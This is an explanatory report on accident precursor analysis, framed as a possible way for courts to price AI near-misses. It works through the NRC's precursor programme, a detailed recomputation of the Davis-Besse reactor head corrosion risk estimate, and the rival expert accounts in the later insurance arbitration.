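# Accident precursor analysis and the probability that an AI near-miss could have become a catastrophe

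## What accident precursor analysis calculates

Accident precursor analysis calculates how likely an incident that ended without disaster was to cause one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civil reactors, has applied it to reactor events since 1979. Engineers and investigators have attempted similar estimates for aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear weapons.

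After an AI system nearly causes a catastrophe but does little actual harm, a US court might want an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was. Punitive damages are money that a court awards beyond compensation, to punish or deter. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using them to charge AI developers for the risk of uninsurable harm, meaning harm so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it afterwards. If the award rises in proportion to the probability of that harm, an estimate of one in ten supports an award a hundred times as large as an estimate of one in a thousand.

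### A tree with two barriers

A near-miss is an incident that caused little or no harm but could have led to a disaster. An accident precursor is an event or fault that forms part of a path to a defined accident, and it can seem minor. For example, a smoke alarm with a flat battery is a precursor to a fatal house fire, even if the house never burns. Analysts find where a precursor lies on such a path by using a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of the ways a system can reach an accident and the probability of each.

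Much of a PRA consists of event trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event, a disturbance such as a pipe break that could begin an accident sequence. A barrier is any equipment, procedure or human action that can stop the sequence, and the tree branches at each barrier according to whether it works or fails. Paths that no barrier stops lead to the end state, the defined disaster whose probability the analyst wants to estimate. In the NRC's programme, the end state is damage to the reactor core.

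In an invented plant with one small event tree, a pipe breaks and a pump should start automatically to replace the lost water. The pump fails one time in ten. If it fails, the operators can open a second water supply by hand, but they fail one time in twenty. The core is damaged only if both the pump and the operators fail. Out of 1,000 pipe breaks, the pump works in 900 on average, and the operators prevent damage in 95 of the other 100, so 5 end in core damage. The probability of core damage given a pipe break is therefore 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

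If the pipe actually breaks and the pump fails, but the operators get the water in and the core survives, the analyst assigns the incident a 0.05 probability of core damage, because 5 of the 100 pipe breaks in which the pump fails end in core damage. That is ten times the probability when the analyst knows only that a pipe broke.

The central rule of the method is visible in that small step. Analysts treat what failed as failed, and they return what worked to its ordinary chance of failing. The result is the conditional probability of catastrophe:

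c = P(end state | initiating event, observed failures)

The right-hand side deliberately leaves out the successes that people observed. An analyst who included them would set the operators' chance of failing to zero, because they did open the second supply, and the result would be 1 × 0 = 0. Every near-miss would get a probability of zero this way, because something stopped the sequence in each of them. An aircraft that landed on its last litre of fuel would be judged to have been in no more danger than one that landed with its tanks half full. The opposite mistake is to leave out the pump failure as well, which gives 0.005 for every pipe break, however badly it went.

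| What the analyst takes as given | Pump's chance of failing | Operators' chance of failing | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe break only | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| The pipe break and the pump failure | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The pipe break and a second supply that was broken all along | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Everything that happened, including the operators' success | 1 | 0 | 0 |

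So 0.05 is best read as meaning that if the same pipe break and pump failure occurred many times, about one occasion in twenty would end in core damage. It is not the chance that this particular incident ended in core damage, since we know it did not.

In the third row of the table, the pipe breaks, the pump starts and the second supply isn't needed, but an inspector later finds that the second supply's valve had rusted shut. Although nothing went visibly wrong on the day, c is 0.1, twice the value for the incident in which the pump failed and the operators had to step in. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives a realistic version. A reactor shuts down automatically and every system needed works. A backup cooling system that wasn't needed fails a test 20 days later, and engineers conclude that it would not have run on the day of the shutdown either,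 so analysts count it as failed.

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.05 is valid only if a pump failure doesn't change how likely the operators are to fail. If a power cut stopped the pump and also put out the lights in the control room, the operators' ordinary failure rate of one in twenty would be far too low an estimate, and c might be several times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC says that analyzing real events helps it correct its risk models, including how they treat such interactions.

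For pumps and valves, analysts can estimate probabilities like the 0.1 and the 0.05 by counting failures over many years of tests and operation. Where such data are missing, they may use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists.

### Faults that no pipe break ever tested

For reactors, c is called the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the probability of core damage given the initiating event and the observed failures. It applies when an initiating event occurred, such as a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown) or a loss of grid power. The analyst sets the probability of that event to 1 and works forward through the tree.

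Many faults are found without an initiating event, such as when a technician tests a pump and it does not start. For these cases, the NRC calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) that the fault caused over the time it existed.

Suppose pipes at the invented plant break once in five years on average, and a break leads to core damage with probability 0.005 if the pump works and 0.05 if it doesn't. The plant's prior risk, the probability of catastrophe as judged before anything has gone wrong, is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 a year. Then someone discovers that the pump had been broken for three months. The chance of a pipe break in three months is about 0.05, so the chance of core damage over that period was 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, compared with 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 with a working pump. The difference, 0.00225, is the ΔCDP. If the fault had lasted one month, the ΔCDP would have been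 a third as large.

How long the fault lasted therefore matters as much as what it was, and can be hard to establish. Plants regularly test the emergency diesel generators that supply them when the grid fails. If a generator fails its monthly test, the investigation may conclude that it had been inoperable since the last test it passed, and analysts then count the whole month. If a reactor trips while equipment is already out of order, analysts make both calculations and the NRC uses the higher result.

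The NRC's programme counts a fault as a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least one in a million. For an initiating event, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the threshold is either a CCDP of one in a million or the CCDP that the same plant would have after an unrecoverable loss of its normal feedwater and of the condenser that carries away its heat, whichever is higher. This rule is meant to exclude routine shutdowns in which no safety equipment failed.

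Precursor thresholds differ between plants, so an event at one plant can count as a precursor while an event with a higher conditional core damage probability (CCDP) at another does not. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant failed and caught fire, causing a reactor trip. The CCDP was 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event was not a precursor. Four months later South Texas 1 lost power from the grid, and that event was a precursor with a CCDP of 4 in a million. The CCDP is therefore better evidence of how dangerous an event was, in court or elsewhere, than the label "precursor".

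An event with a core damage probability of at least one in ten thousand is an important precursor, and one of at least one in a thousand is a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. Significant precursors are rare. One occurred in February 1996 at Catawba 2, when a transformer shorted out during a storm and the plant lost its outside power. Both emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them to its circuit, and the operators took 2 hours and 25 minutes to close it. The core was not damaged, but the NRC estimates the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000. Under the central rule, this estimate counts the chance that the working generator could have failed, based on its ordinary reliability. The latest significant precursor on the NRC's list is the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse in 2002, at 6 in 1,000.

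### How the NRC gets from a report to a number

The programme grew out of a dispute about PRA. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, which estimated the risk of reactor accidents from models of how plants could fail. The commission then appointed an independent group, usually called the Lewis Committee, to examine the study. The committee reported in 1978 and wanted the NRC to make more use of what was actually happening at plants. It recommended that analysts put any potentially significant precursor through the kind of analysis in WASH-1400, and that their peers review the work.

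The Three Mile Island accident followed in March 1979, and the precursor programme began that year. An NRC special inquiry into the accident also concluded that both the industry and the regulator had to evaluate operating experience systematically. In 1998 the commission moved the programme to its research office and instructed that its assessments remain independent of licensing, so the people who calculate how close a plant came to disaster are separate from those who decide whether it may operate.

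The analysis starts with licensee event reports. Section 50.73 of the NRC's regulations requires the licensee, the company licensed to run a reactor, to report certain events and faults. In a typical recent year, the Idaho National Laboratory, working as a contractor, reads 100 to 200 of these reports and compares each with a list of criteria. The criteria cover shutdowns with complications, initiating events such as a loss of grid power or a leak of reactor coolant, failures in safety systems, and any other event that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage. About 85 percent of the reports are not analysed further.

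An NRC analyst reviews the remaining events. A rough calculation is often enough: the analyst makes pessimistic assumptions about how long the equipment was out of action and how completely it had failed, and if the result is still below one in a million, a finer calculation isn't needed. Some events need no calculation at all. At Hatch 2 in December 2023, a false signal shut off a high-pressure cooling system for about four hours. The analyst ruled the event out because the plant's operating rules allowed 14 days for repairs.

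The arithmetic in the tree is easy to check, but it depends on an earlier engineering judgement about whether equipment failed or worked, and that judgement can decide the result. At Dresden 2 in November 2023, staff found a pocket of air in the pipes of the same kind of cooling system and declared the system inoperable. A contractor to the licensee later concluded that the air would not have stopped the system from doing its job. The NRC's analyst accepted this, so there was no failure to put into the model and the event was not a precursor. If the contractor had concluded the opposite, the analyst would have treated the system as failed.

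Events that remain after the analyst's review get a detailed analysis, unless the NRC already has a usable risk rating from its inspectors. The agency keeps a risk model of each plant, and the analyst changes that model to represent the event, marking the equipment that failed as unavailable and adding anything about the incident that the standard version leaves out. The first estimate ignores anything the crew might have done to recover from the failures. The analyst then considers whether the crew could have restored the lost function by another route or repaired the broken part in time.

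This order shows how much the answer depends on human rescue. In the invented plant, c was 0.05 once the pump had failed. If the crew would repair the pump in time six times out of ten, c falls to 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. A licensee and its critics could agree on every valve and pump and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of two or three, because they disagree about what a tired crew would have achieved in half an hour.

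The analyst also reruns the model with different values for the most uncertain inputs, a step known as sensitivity analysis. This is especially important for near-misses because, after one barrier has failed, there are fewer failure probabilities left to multiply, and an error in any of them changes the result proportionally. In the invented plant, doubling the operators' chance of failing doubles c.

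A second analyst and the head of the branch then review every potential precursor, including those below the threshold. Managers of the risk analysis division also review those above it. The licensee has 30 days to comment on the assumptions and results, and the NRC then finalizes and publishes the analysis.

The inspectors' ratings come from a separate NRC programme, the significance determination process, which rates shortcomings in a licensee's performance by colour. Green is below one in a million, white runs from there to one in 100,000, yellow from there to one in 10,000, and red is anything higher. The precursor programme may adopt the colour as its own result if there was no reactor trip and the inspectors had not left out another fault present at the same time. This saves work, but a white finding gives only a range, whose top is ten times its bottom. That is precise enough for deciding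 which plant to inspect next, but an award proportional to the probability would be uncertain by the same factor of ten.

The two programmes also differ on blame. Inspectors rate an event only where the licensee did something wrong, whereas a precursor analysis also covers failures that were nobody's fault and equipment that was out of service for planned maintenance. After a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the NRC issued a preliminary finding against the licensee, but dropped it after deciding that no performance deficiency had caused the failure. The precursor programme separately calculated a ΔCDP of 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other. A court that punishes a defendant has to establish both how near the disaster was and how badly the defendant behaved, and the NRC's practice shows that the first does not depend on the second.

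Several gaps in the procedure can make a result too low. The most dangerous combinations involve two faults that overlap in time, and analysts look for them by searching the plant's other reports, going back at most one year. The search can miss the failure of a single line of equipment in a system that has several, because licensees do not usually have to report it, although inspection reports reveal some of these failures. If a later report reveals an overlapping fault after an analysis is complete, the NRC does not redo the analysis. It accounts for the overlap only if the later report itself passes the screening. Most of the plant models also leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so the analyst has to judge their contribution separately. These gaps are documented, but they make a published figure such as 4 in a million less exact than it looks.

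### Ten precursors in 2024

The latest detailed figures in this report are for 2024, although the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 licensee event reports for the year. The first screening removed 141, and analysis of the remaining 24 identified nine precursors. A tenth came from inspectors' preliminary finding at Waterford about a diesel generator that had failed a 24-hour test, an event for which the licensee had filed no report.

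Eight of the ten results came from inspection findings, so for most of that year's precursors the programme had a colour rather than a calculated number. The two independent analyses both concerned South Texas 1. One was of the loss of grid power, at 4 in a million. The other was of a relief valve that had been out of order for a year, with a preliminary figure of 3 in a million. No event in 2024 came close to the level of a significant precursor.

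From 2015 to 2024 the programme found 74 precursors, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them were important precursors, both losses of grid power, and according to Hunter these two account for about 65 percent of the risk from all 74. On average, each of the two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

Hunter finds no statistically significant rise in the rate of precursors and takes this as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. The count is weak evidence for that. Two events contribute more to the total risk than the other 72 combined, so one more serious event could make a decade's total much worse while barely changing the number of precursors. The method is mostly useful for telling the few serious events apart from the many minor ones, which requires the individual calculations to be right.

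They also depend on what licensees report, and that may change. On 11 September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules. Its aims include new requirements for reporting nonemergency events at nuclear plants and a lighter burden of routine reports, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The Health Physics Society's list of planned NRC rules (HPS, 2026) shows that the revision covers Part 50 of the regulations, which contains the duty to file licensee event reports (section 50.73). The duty could therefore change, though neither source mentions that section. The public has 30 days after official publication to comment, so as of early October 2026 the revision is still a proposal and the existing duty stands. If a final rule narrows the duty, fewer reports will reach the Idaho screeners, and the number of precursors identified could fall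 even if no reactor becomes safer.

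## The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse, 2002: the calculation step by step

Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, is the most recent US plant to have had a significant precursor. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) at 6 in 1,000 for the year before the plant shut down in February 2002. According to the NRC (2004), only four of the 18 events that had reached 1 in 1,000 since 1979 had higher estimates, and one of those was the Three Mile Island accident. The 2005 analysis includes its inputs, so readers can reproduce most of the calculation with a pocket calculator.

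### Three faults in one plant

During an inspection in February 2002, the licensee, FirstEnergy, found leaking cracks in three of the nozzles that carry the control rods through the reactor head. The head is the thick steel lid of the vessel that holds the core. One of the nozzles came loose while workers were repairing it. Leaking coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a cavity into the steel around it. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gave the cavity's size as 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep.

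Only the cladding, a stainless steel lining about a quarter of an inch thick, remained at the bottom of the cavity. It alone held back water at 2,165 pounds per square inch (psi) over an area of about 16.5 square inches, a load of roughly 16 tonnes. FirstEnergy concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years, though experts in a later insurance arbitration disagreed about how fast the cavity grew.

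FirstEnergy found the other two faults while the reactor had no fuel in it. In September 2002 it determined that loose paint and other debris could block the screen over the emergency sump, a pit in the containment building where spilled water collects. In October it found that fibrous debris in the water could wreck the high-pressure injection pumps, which use the water they pump to lubricate a bearing. Neither fault was related to the corrosion. The pumps' design error and the unsuitable paint had both been there since the plant was built.

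### How a hole in the head could damage the core

If the cladding had burst, water would have sprayed out of the vessel and the control rods would have dropped to stop the chain reaction. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after that, so pumps have to keep it covered with water for a long time. At first, the pumps could easily have done this. Engineers had designed the injection systems for a pipe break about twenty times the area of the corroded patch, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

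The danger comes later, when the storage tank that first supplies the pumps runs low. Operators then switch the pumps to the sump, where water from the hole collects, and the pumps return that water to the vessel, a process called recirculation. If debris has blocked the sump screen by then, the pumps can't draw enough water, the water left around the fuel boils off, and the core overheats.

The size of the hole determines which pumps the plant needs. A large break lowers the pressure quickly, so the low-pressure pumps are enough. After a medium or small break the pressure stays high, but the operators can lower it by cooling the reactor through its steam generators, and then the low-pressure pumps are again enough. If the operators can't do this, the plant depends on the high-pressure pumps, which at Davis-Besse would have failed if the water contained fibre.

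The calculation stops at core damage. People outside the plant would have been harmed only if radioactivity had also escaped from the concrete containment building, and the NRC told editors in 2004 that its figure was not an estimate of how likely that was.

### The large break

In a normal year the chance of a large break at Davis-Besse is about 5 in a million. For the year before the discovery, the analysts raised it to 0.03, which is six thousand times as high. They put the chance that debris would then block the sump at 0.2, and the chance that the pumps would be unable to keep going in spite of the blockage at 0.8:

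0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

This product is about four-fifths of the whole ΔCDP. The NRC gives a slightly lower figure for the sequence, 0.0044, because 0.03 is rounded up from 0.02645. Using the unrounded value lowers the product to 0.0042. The operators might also fail to switch the pumps over to the sump (a chance of 0.01), which adds 0.0003. The sum agrees with the NRC's figure to within rounding.

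The 0.8 in the NRC's model is the probability that the pumps couldn't run once debris had cut the water pressure at their inlets below the margin that the design requires. The analysts counted the sump as failed at that point, although pumps can sometimes run with less pressure. The model's label for the 0.8, an operator failing to recover the sump, is misleading.

The analysts gave the operators no credit for rescue measures. Davis-Besse had no procedure for a blocked sump and no way to flush the screen backwards. Its procedure for refilling the tank was written for a different accident, and no training or analysis supported using it in this one. A Los Alamos study of a generic plant did count such measures, and put the overall chance of failure after a large break at 0.4. The analysts went through the measures with staff at Davis-Besse and judged the study too optimistic. Using 0.4 instead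 of 0.8 would lower the probability of the main sequence to 0.0024.

### What medium and small breaks add

Medium breaks add about 0.0012. The probability of a medium break during the year was 0.015, of which 0.01 was the chance that a cracked nozzle would shoot out of the head and 0.005 the chance that the cavity would rupture. After a break, the operators would have needed to cool the reactor quickly, and the analysts gave them a 0.06 chance of failing. If they failed, the high-pressure pumps would have needed to recirculate the water, and the analysts treated the failure of those pumps as certain. Even if the operators had succeeded, a blocked sump could have made the low-pressure pumps fail.

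Small breaks were by far the most likely, with a probability of 0.17 for the year, yet they add only about 0.0003 to the probability of core damage. The operators' chance of failing to cool the reactor is much lower after a small break, at 0.001. The other paths to core damage require a series of ordinary faults, such as broken fans in the rooms that house the pumps.

| Break | Chance in the year | What then fails | Product | NRC's figure |
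|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.03 | Sump (0.2), pumps with a blocked sump (0.8) | 0.0048 | 0.0044 |
| Medium | 0.015 | Fast cooling (0.06), high-pressure pumps (1) | 0.0009 | 0.00091 |
| Medium | 0.015 | Sump (0.03), pumps with a blocked sump (0.5) | 0.0002 | 0.00027 |
| Small | 0.17 | Cooling (0.001), high-pressure pumps (1) | 0.00017 | 0.00018 |
| Small | 0.17 | Ordinary equipment faults | – | 0.00012 or 0.00017 |

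The probabilities of all the sequences, including some too small to list, add up to 0.0062. Without the three faults, the plant would have had a 0.00006 chance of core damage that year. The difference is 0.0061, which the NRC rounds to 6 in 1,000.

The published tables contain inconsistencies that an opposing expert would find quickly and that would be awkward to explain in court. The last row has two values because the NRC printed both. Another column gives the increase from a medium break without fast cooling as 0.0017, almost twice the 0.00091 printed beside it, although subtracting the normal risk should make the number smaller. A medium-break probability of about 3 percent would produce roughly that figure, and one of the attachments still lists 3 percent, so the analysts may have kept part of the table from an earlier run. Using 3 percent throughout would raise the total only slightly,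 to about 0.007.

### Where the inputs came from

Nobody had foreseen this kind of damage, so there were no failure statistics for it. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used expert elicitation to estimate how wide the cavity might have been in February 2001 and how long before then the flaws had begun. They combined these estimates with a range of growth rates for the cavity and the cracks. A computer then repeatedly drew values at random, and each draw produced a hypothetical head as it might have been by February 2002. The researchers used the measured properties of the metal to calculate whether each head's cladding would have burst and how large the hole would have been.

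In the best estimate, the head held in 80 percent of simulated cases, with a small break in 17 percent, a medium break in 0.5 percent and a large break in 2.6 percent. Large breaks made up about one in eight of the simulated failures but accounted for about 70 percent of the risk. The chance of a nozzle shooting out came from a separate model. NRC staff had earlier put it at 0.02 when they rated the damage, and further work halved that estimate.

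The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance that debris would plug a sump at one in a million, with no significant explanation. The NRC's plant models later used 1 in 20,000, a value taken from a 1989 study. In 2002, a study of 69 US plants compared the debris likely to reach each sump screen with the amount needed to block it. For a large break, it rated blockage "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 0.9, at 53 of the plants. If that study was right, analysts had for decades used a probability that was too low by a factor of thousands, without giving it much thought.

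In that study, "likely" meant 0.6, "possible" meant 0.4, and "unlikely" meant 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. The analysts used the same scale for Davis-Besse and chose 0.6 for a large pipe break with the containment in its normal state. A break in the head was less of a threat because there was almost no fibrous insulation nearby to tear loose, and fibre makes a screen clog much more easily. With the bad paint and debris added, they arrived at a range of 0.1 to 0.4.

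The analysts took the geometric mean of this range, the square root of the two values multiplied together: √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2. This is twice the low estimate and half the high one. The same method gave √(0.01 × 0.1), or about 0.03, for medium breaks and about 0.003 for small ones. The analysts had two credible estimates that were far apart and considered a central value prudent, though no data pointed to the middle of the range.

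If the probability of sump failure is 0.1, the probability of the main sequence is 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0024. If it is 0.4, the result is 0.0096. NRC staff were less concerned, and judged on their question-and-answer page that blockage was unlikely to be a significant threat after a rupture of the head. That judgment is hard to compare with 0.2 because "unlikely" on the 2002 scale could mean 0.1, which would halve the probability of the main sequence, or 0.001, which would make it 200 times smaller.

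The pump input is the best supported of the three. FirstEnergy had the pumps tested at Wyle Laboratories under NRC oversight, and they failed fairly quickly in water containing even small amounts of fibre. The analysts assumed the sump water would not have been perfectly clean, so they set the probability of pump failure to 1 for medium and small breaks.

### How far the result moves

Risk analysts usually give each uncertain input a probability distribution and have a computer combine them, which produces a range around the result. The NRC's analysts gave no such range for Davis-Besse because their methods for the breaks and the sump had not produced distributions that would fit into a standard calculation. Instead, they varied one major input at a time and recorded how the ΔCDP changed.

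| What the analysts changed | ΔCDP |
|---|---|
| Nothing (best estimate) | 0.006 |
| Break probabilities, from the mildest to the worst case they ran | 0.003 to 0.03 |
| Sump at the old value of 1 in 20,000 | 0.002 |
| Sump at the low estimate for every break size | 0.004 |
| Sump at the high estimate for every break size | 0.01 |
| Sump certain to fail, pumps unable to run without it | 0.04 |
| High-pressure pumps working normally | 0.005 |
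| High-pressure recirculation failing in every scenario | 0.009 |

The NRC's final analysis describes the sump results as running from the middle of the 10⁻³ range to high in the 10⁻² range, or from about 0.005 to nearly 0.1. But the cases it lists run from 0.002 to 0.04, and the analysts call the highest one unrealistic. *Transmittal of Preliminary Davis-Besse ASP Analysis for Internal and Licensee Peer Review* (Baranowsky, 2004) gives the preliminary analysis's overall range as low in the 10⁻³ range to low in the 10⁻² range, which fits the listed cases better.

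The analysts ranked the sump as the largest source of uncertainty, followed by the breaks and then the pumps. The pump estimate had the best evidence behind it, while the sump and break estimates rested largely on judgement. The size of a break affects the result more than the chance of one. In the worst of the nine Oak Ridge cases, the chance of any break was 25 percent instead of 20, but nearly all of those breaks were medium or large, and the ΔCDP came to 0.028.

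Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when two estimates are wrong in the same direction. The worst Oak Ridge case has a large-break probability of 0.086, and the high sump estimate is 0.4. Both values come from the analysts' own ranges. Together they give 0.086 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.027 for the main sequence alone, nearly six times the best estimate. The analysts also noted that their cases did not consider that other experts or differently worded questions might have produced other answers, or that FirstEnergy might have found the damage on a different date.

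None of the combined cases fell below the 1 in 1,000 threshold for a significant precursor, so the classification is much more robust than the estimated probability, which varies by a factor of ten or more.

Baranowsky, who headed the branch that did the work, circulated the preliminary analysis within the NRC in September 2004 and asked that it be sent to FirstEnergy for review. The final version gives the same figure, 6 in 1,000, and includes no comments from the company.

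### Seen from a year earlier

By 2005 engineers had a good idea of how strong the corroded head had been. Thadani (2004), in *Update on Structural Integrity Assessment of Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*, used tests on cladding and a detailed model of the cavity to estimate that the cladding would have failed at between 2,700 and 3,300 psi. The operating pressure was 2,165 psi, and the relief valves open at 2,500 psi. He thought that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months, with a median of 5, before the cladding failed. Kirk (2004), in *Reports Detailing Structural Analysis of Corrosion Wastage at Davis Besse*, widened the range to between 2 and 22 months. He added that the cladding showed no sign of the tearing that must come before a failure, which strongly suggested that it was not close to failing when the plant shut down.

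In a side calculation, the NRC took the head as FirstEnergy found it and estimated only the chance that it would have burst. With the cavity at its final size for a whole year, the chance of a break, mostly from pressure surges, was about 2 in 10,000. If every such break is assumed to be a large one, multiplying by 0.2 and 0.8 gives about 3 in 100,000 for the cavity, nearly two hundred times less than the published ΔCDP.

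For the main calculation, the analysts treated the condition of the head at discovery as uncertain. They started from February 2001, with a cavity whose width the experts could only estimate, and counted the ways the following year might have gone. About one in five ended with a break, though no break had occurred when FirstEnergy found the cavity.

This choice follows the method's central rule, which is to assign whatever worked its ordinary chance of failing. Nobody was controlling the cavity's growth or even knew the cavity was there, so it was luck that it grew slowly enough for the cladding to last until an inspection, just as it is luck when the only remaining pump starts. An analyst who fixes the cavity at its final size gives the plant credit for that luck.

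One could reasonably object that the size of the cavity in February 2002 is a physical fact about what had gone wrong, and that the rule also requires analysts to keep observed failures as they were. On this reading, the NRC set aside some of its best evidence, the measurements of the real head, in favour of experts' guesses about its earlier condition. The two calculations measure different things, so more metallurgy would not settle the matter. The published figure measures how dangerous it was to run the plant for that year, while the side calculation comes nearer to measuring how close the head was to bursting at the end of it.

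The NRC's figure also differs from what a well-informed person would have estimated in February 2001. Nobody knew about the cavity then, so a risk model of the plant would have used the ordinary 5 in a million for a large break. The analysts used hindsight to establish that the fault existed, but left out what they knew about how the year had ended.

### One figure for three faults

NRC inspectors had already rated the faults separately, giving the head a red finding, the most serious colour, the sump a yellow and the pumps a white. As a check, the precursor analysts also analysed each fault by itself. Their best estimates were 6 in 10,000 for the head, about 1 in a million for the sump and about 3 in a million for the pumps. The sump estimate belongs in the white range, but the analysts thought it uncertain enough to support the yellow rating.

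Adding the three separate figures gives little more than 6 in 10,000, about a tenth of the 6 in 1,000 found by assessing the faults together. An investigator who used the sum would have put Davis-Besse below the level at which the NRC reports events to Congress.

The faults' separate risks can't simply be added, because the faults lie on the same accident path, where their probabilities multiply. A blocked sump does no harm until something breaks. If large breaks have a yearly chance of 5 in a million, and the sump then fails with probability 0.2 × 0.8, core damage results less than once in a million years. If the reactor head has a 0.03 chance of a large break, the same sump gives a core damage probability of 0.0048. Baranowsky explained that inspectors usually analyse faults separately so that each finding gets its own rating, while precursor analysts combine them because the plant ran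 with all three at once.

Another part of the tenfold gap arises because, for the head alone, the analysts used the old sump value of 1 in 20,000, which their own attachment suggests is too low. They also ran a case with the corroded head, the faulty pumps, and a sump rated on the newer scale but without the bad paint and extra debris. The ΔCDP was still between 0.002 and 0.004, so the paint and debris account for between a third and two-thirds of the final 0.006.

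## The same event in an insurance arbitration: rival experts and disputed inputs

The corrosion kept Davis-Besse shut for two years. FirstEnergy spent $600 million on repairs and replacement power, according to Insurance Journal (2007). It claimed $200 million from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer whose members own nuclear plants. NEIL disputed the claim, so the two companies went to arbitration, a private hearing whose panel would have decided whether the policy covered the damage.

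The policy covered only "a sudden and fortuitous event", meaning one that happened by chance and nobody could have foreseen. It excluded ordinary wear and tear, and FirstEnergy had to prove that its loss qualified. But in 2002 the company's own investigators had told the NRC that the nozzle had leaked for six to eight years and that staff should have found the leak. The claim would be much stronger if most of the cavity had formed within a few months and no earlier inspection could have revealed it.

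Hagan (2007), who ran FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, describes in *Response to Demand for Information* how the company hired experts to make that case. The engineering firm Exponent, working with Altran Solutions, wrote a 661-page report on how the cavity had formed. Roger Mattson, a former NRC official, wrote another 96 pages on the plant's programme for controlling boric acid corrosion. NEIL argued that FirstEnergy had wilfully violated that programme and so should have expected the damage.

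### Two accounts of the same hole

FirstEnergy's investigators had worked from plant records, interviews and inspection videos. They concluded that the nozzle was leaking by 1996, then used an average rate of crack growth to estimate when the crack had started. At 4 mm a year, a crack takes four years to get through a 16 mm nozzle wall, so they put its start at about 1990, give or take three years. They thought serious corrosion began around 1998. The cavity was about 8 inches at its longest, which implies growth of 2 inches a year on average and perhaps 4 near the end.

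Exponent based its analysis on Argonne National Laboratory's tests of samples from the nozzle itself, in which cracks grew up to four times as fast as the industry's reference curve predicted. Cullen and Collins (2007), in *Assessment of Exponent Report Project Number BN63097.001*, summarize the resulting timeline for the NRC. In this timeline, a crack took 3.2 years to get through the nozzle and another 2.3 years to reach the length that FirstEnergy found in 2002. The leak began at 0.0004 gallons a minute, or about two litres a day. In October or November 2001, the growing cavity exposed another crack, in the weld around the nozzle, and the leak became eight times as large. Most of the steel loss then occurred in four to five months.

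| | FirstEnergy's investigators, 2002 | Exponent, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Crack starts | About 1990 | Late 1996 |
| Leak starts | By 1996 | Mid-1999 |
| Serious corrosion starts | About 1998 | 2001 |
| Most of the cavity forms | Over about four years | Over four to five months |
| Visible on a clean head in spring 2000 | Yes | No |

Exponent also wrote that the cavity could have formed in "as little as a few weeks". This was its extreme case, in which the escaping water alone cut away all the steel, but the phrase was prominent in the dispute that followed.

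Some of the best evidence against Exponent came from clogged air filters. In 1999 the filters on the radiation monitors began to fill with boric acid and rust, and staff replaced 83 of them in two and a half months. According to Exponent's timeline, the crack had only just passed the top of the weld by then, and even a year later the leak would have left less than a cubic inch of boric acid on the head. Exponent blamed leaking gaskets for the much larger deposits that inspectors had seen there. But in 1998 inspectors had found only one minor gasket leak, near the edge of the head, while the deposits surrounded 19 nozzles.

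The older account had weaknesses too. The investigators hadn't known how fast cracks grew in this metal, and nobody discovered the crack in the weld until 2003. The investigators also couldn't explain why the plant's air coolers, which boric acid had repeatedly fouled, stopped needing cleaning in May 2001, when the leak should have been getting worse. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a nozzle could leak for years and most of the steel around it could still disappear in a final burst. They conflict most directly over whether anyone could have seen the leak in 2000, which was also what mattered most for the insurance claim.

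### What faster corrosion does to the risk estimate

The NRC had published its estimate of 6 in 1,000 before Exponent wrote its report. The growth rate affects only one of the three factors in the main part of that estimate, the chance of a large break (0.03), and not the figures for the sump and the pumps. Paint and debris would block the sump just as much whether the steel had corroded over four years or four months.

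The growth rate also affects the chances of small and medium breaks. Faster cracking could make a nozzle more likely to shoot out too, but only a crack that runs around the nozzle can cause that, and the long crack at Davis-Besse ran lengthwise.

The Oak Ridge simulation started from February 2001, so faster corrosion would make more of the simulated heads burst within the year if nothing else changed. If the chance of a large break doubled to 0.06, the probability of the main sequence would double from 0.0048 to 0.0096.

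But Exponent changed the starting point as well as the rate. It claimed that there was hardly any cavity in February 2001 and that the head stayed strong until the autumn. If so, the plant ran with a badly weakened head for only a few months, which could lower the chance of a break. In the NRC's side calculation, the chance of a break was 2 in 10,000 for a whole year with the cavity at its final size, so it would be below 1 in 10,000 for five months.

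This still doesn't settle whether the probability should be higher or lower than the NRC's, because the date when the rapid corrosion began was partly luck. If the cavity had exposed the weld crack in July 2001 instead of October, the steel would have corroded rapidly for three more months before the February inspection. Thadani had estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the cladding failed, and at Exponent's rates three months might have been enough. An analyst who treated the starting date as uncertain, in keeping with the precursor method, could arrive at a higher probability than the NRC's.

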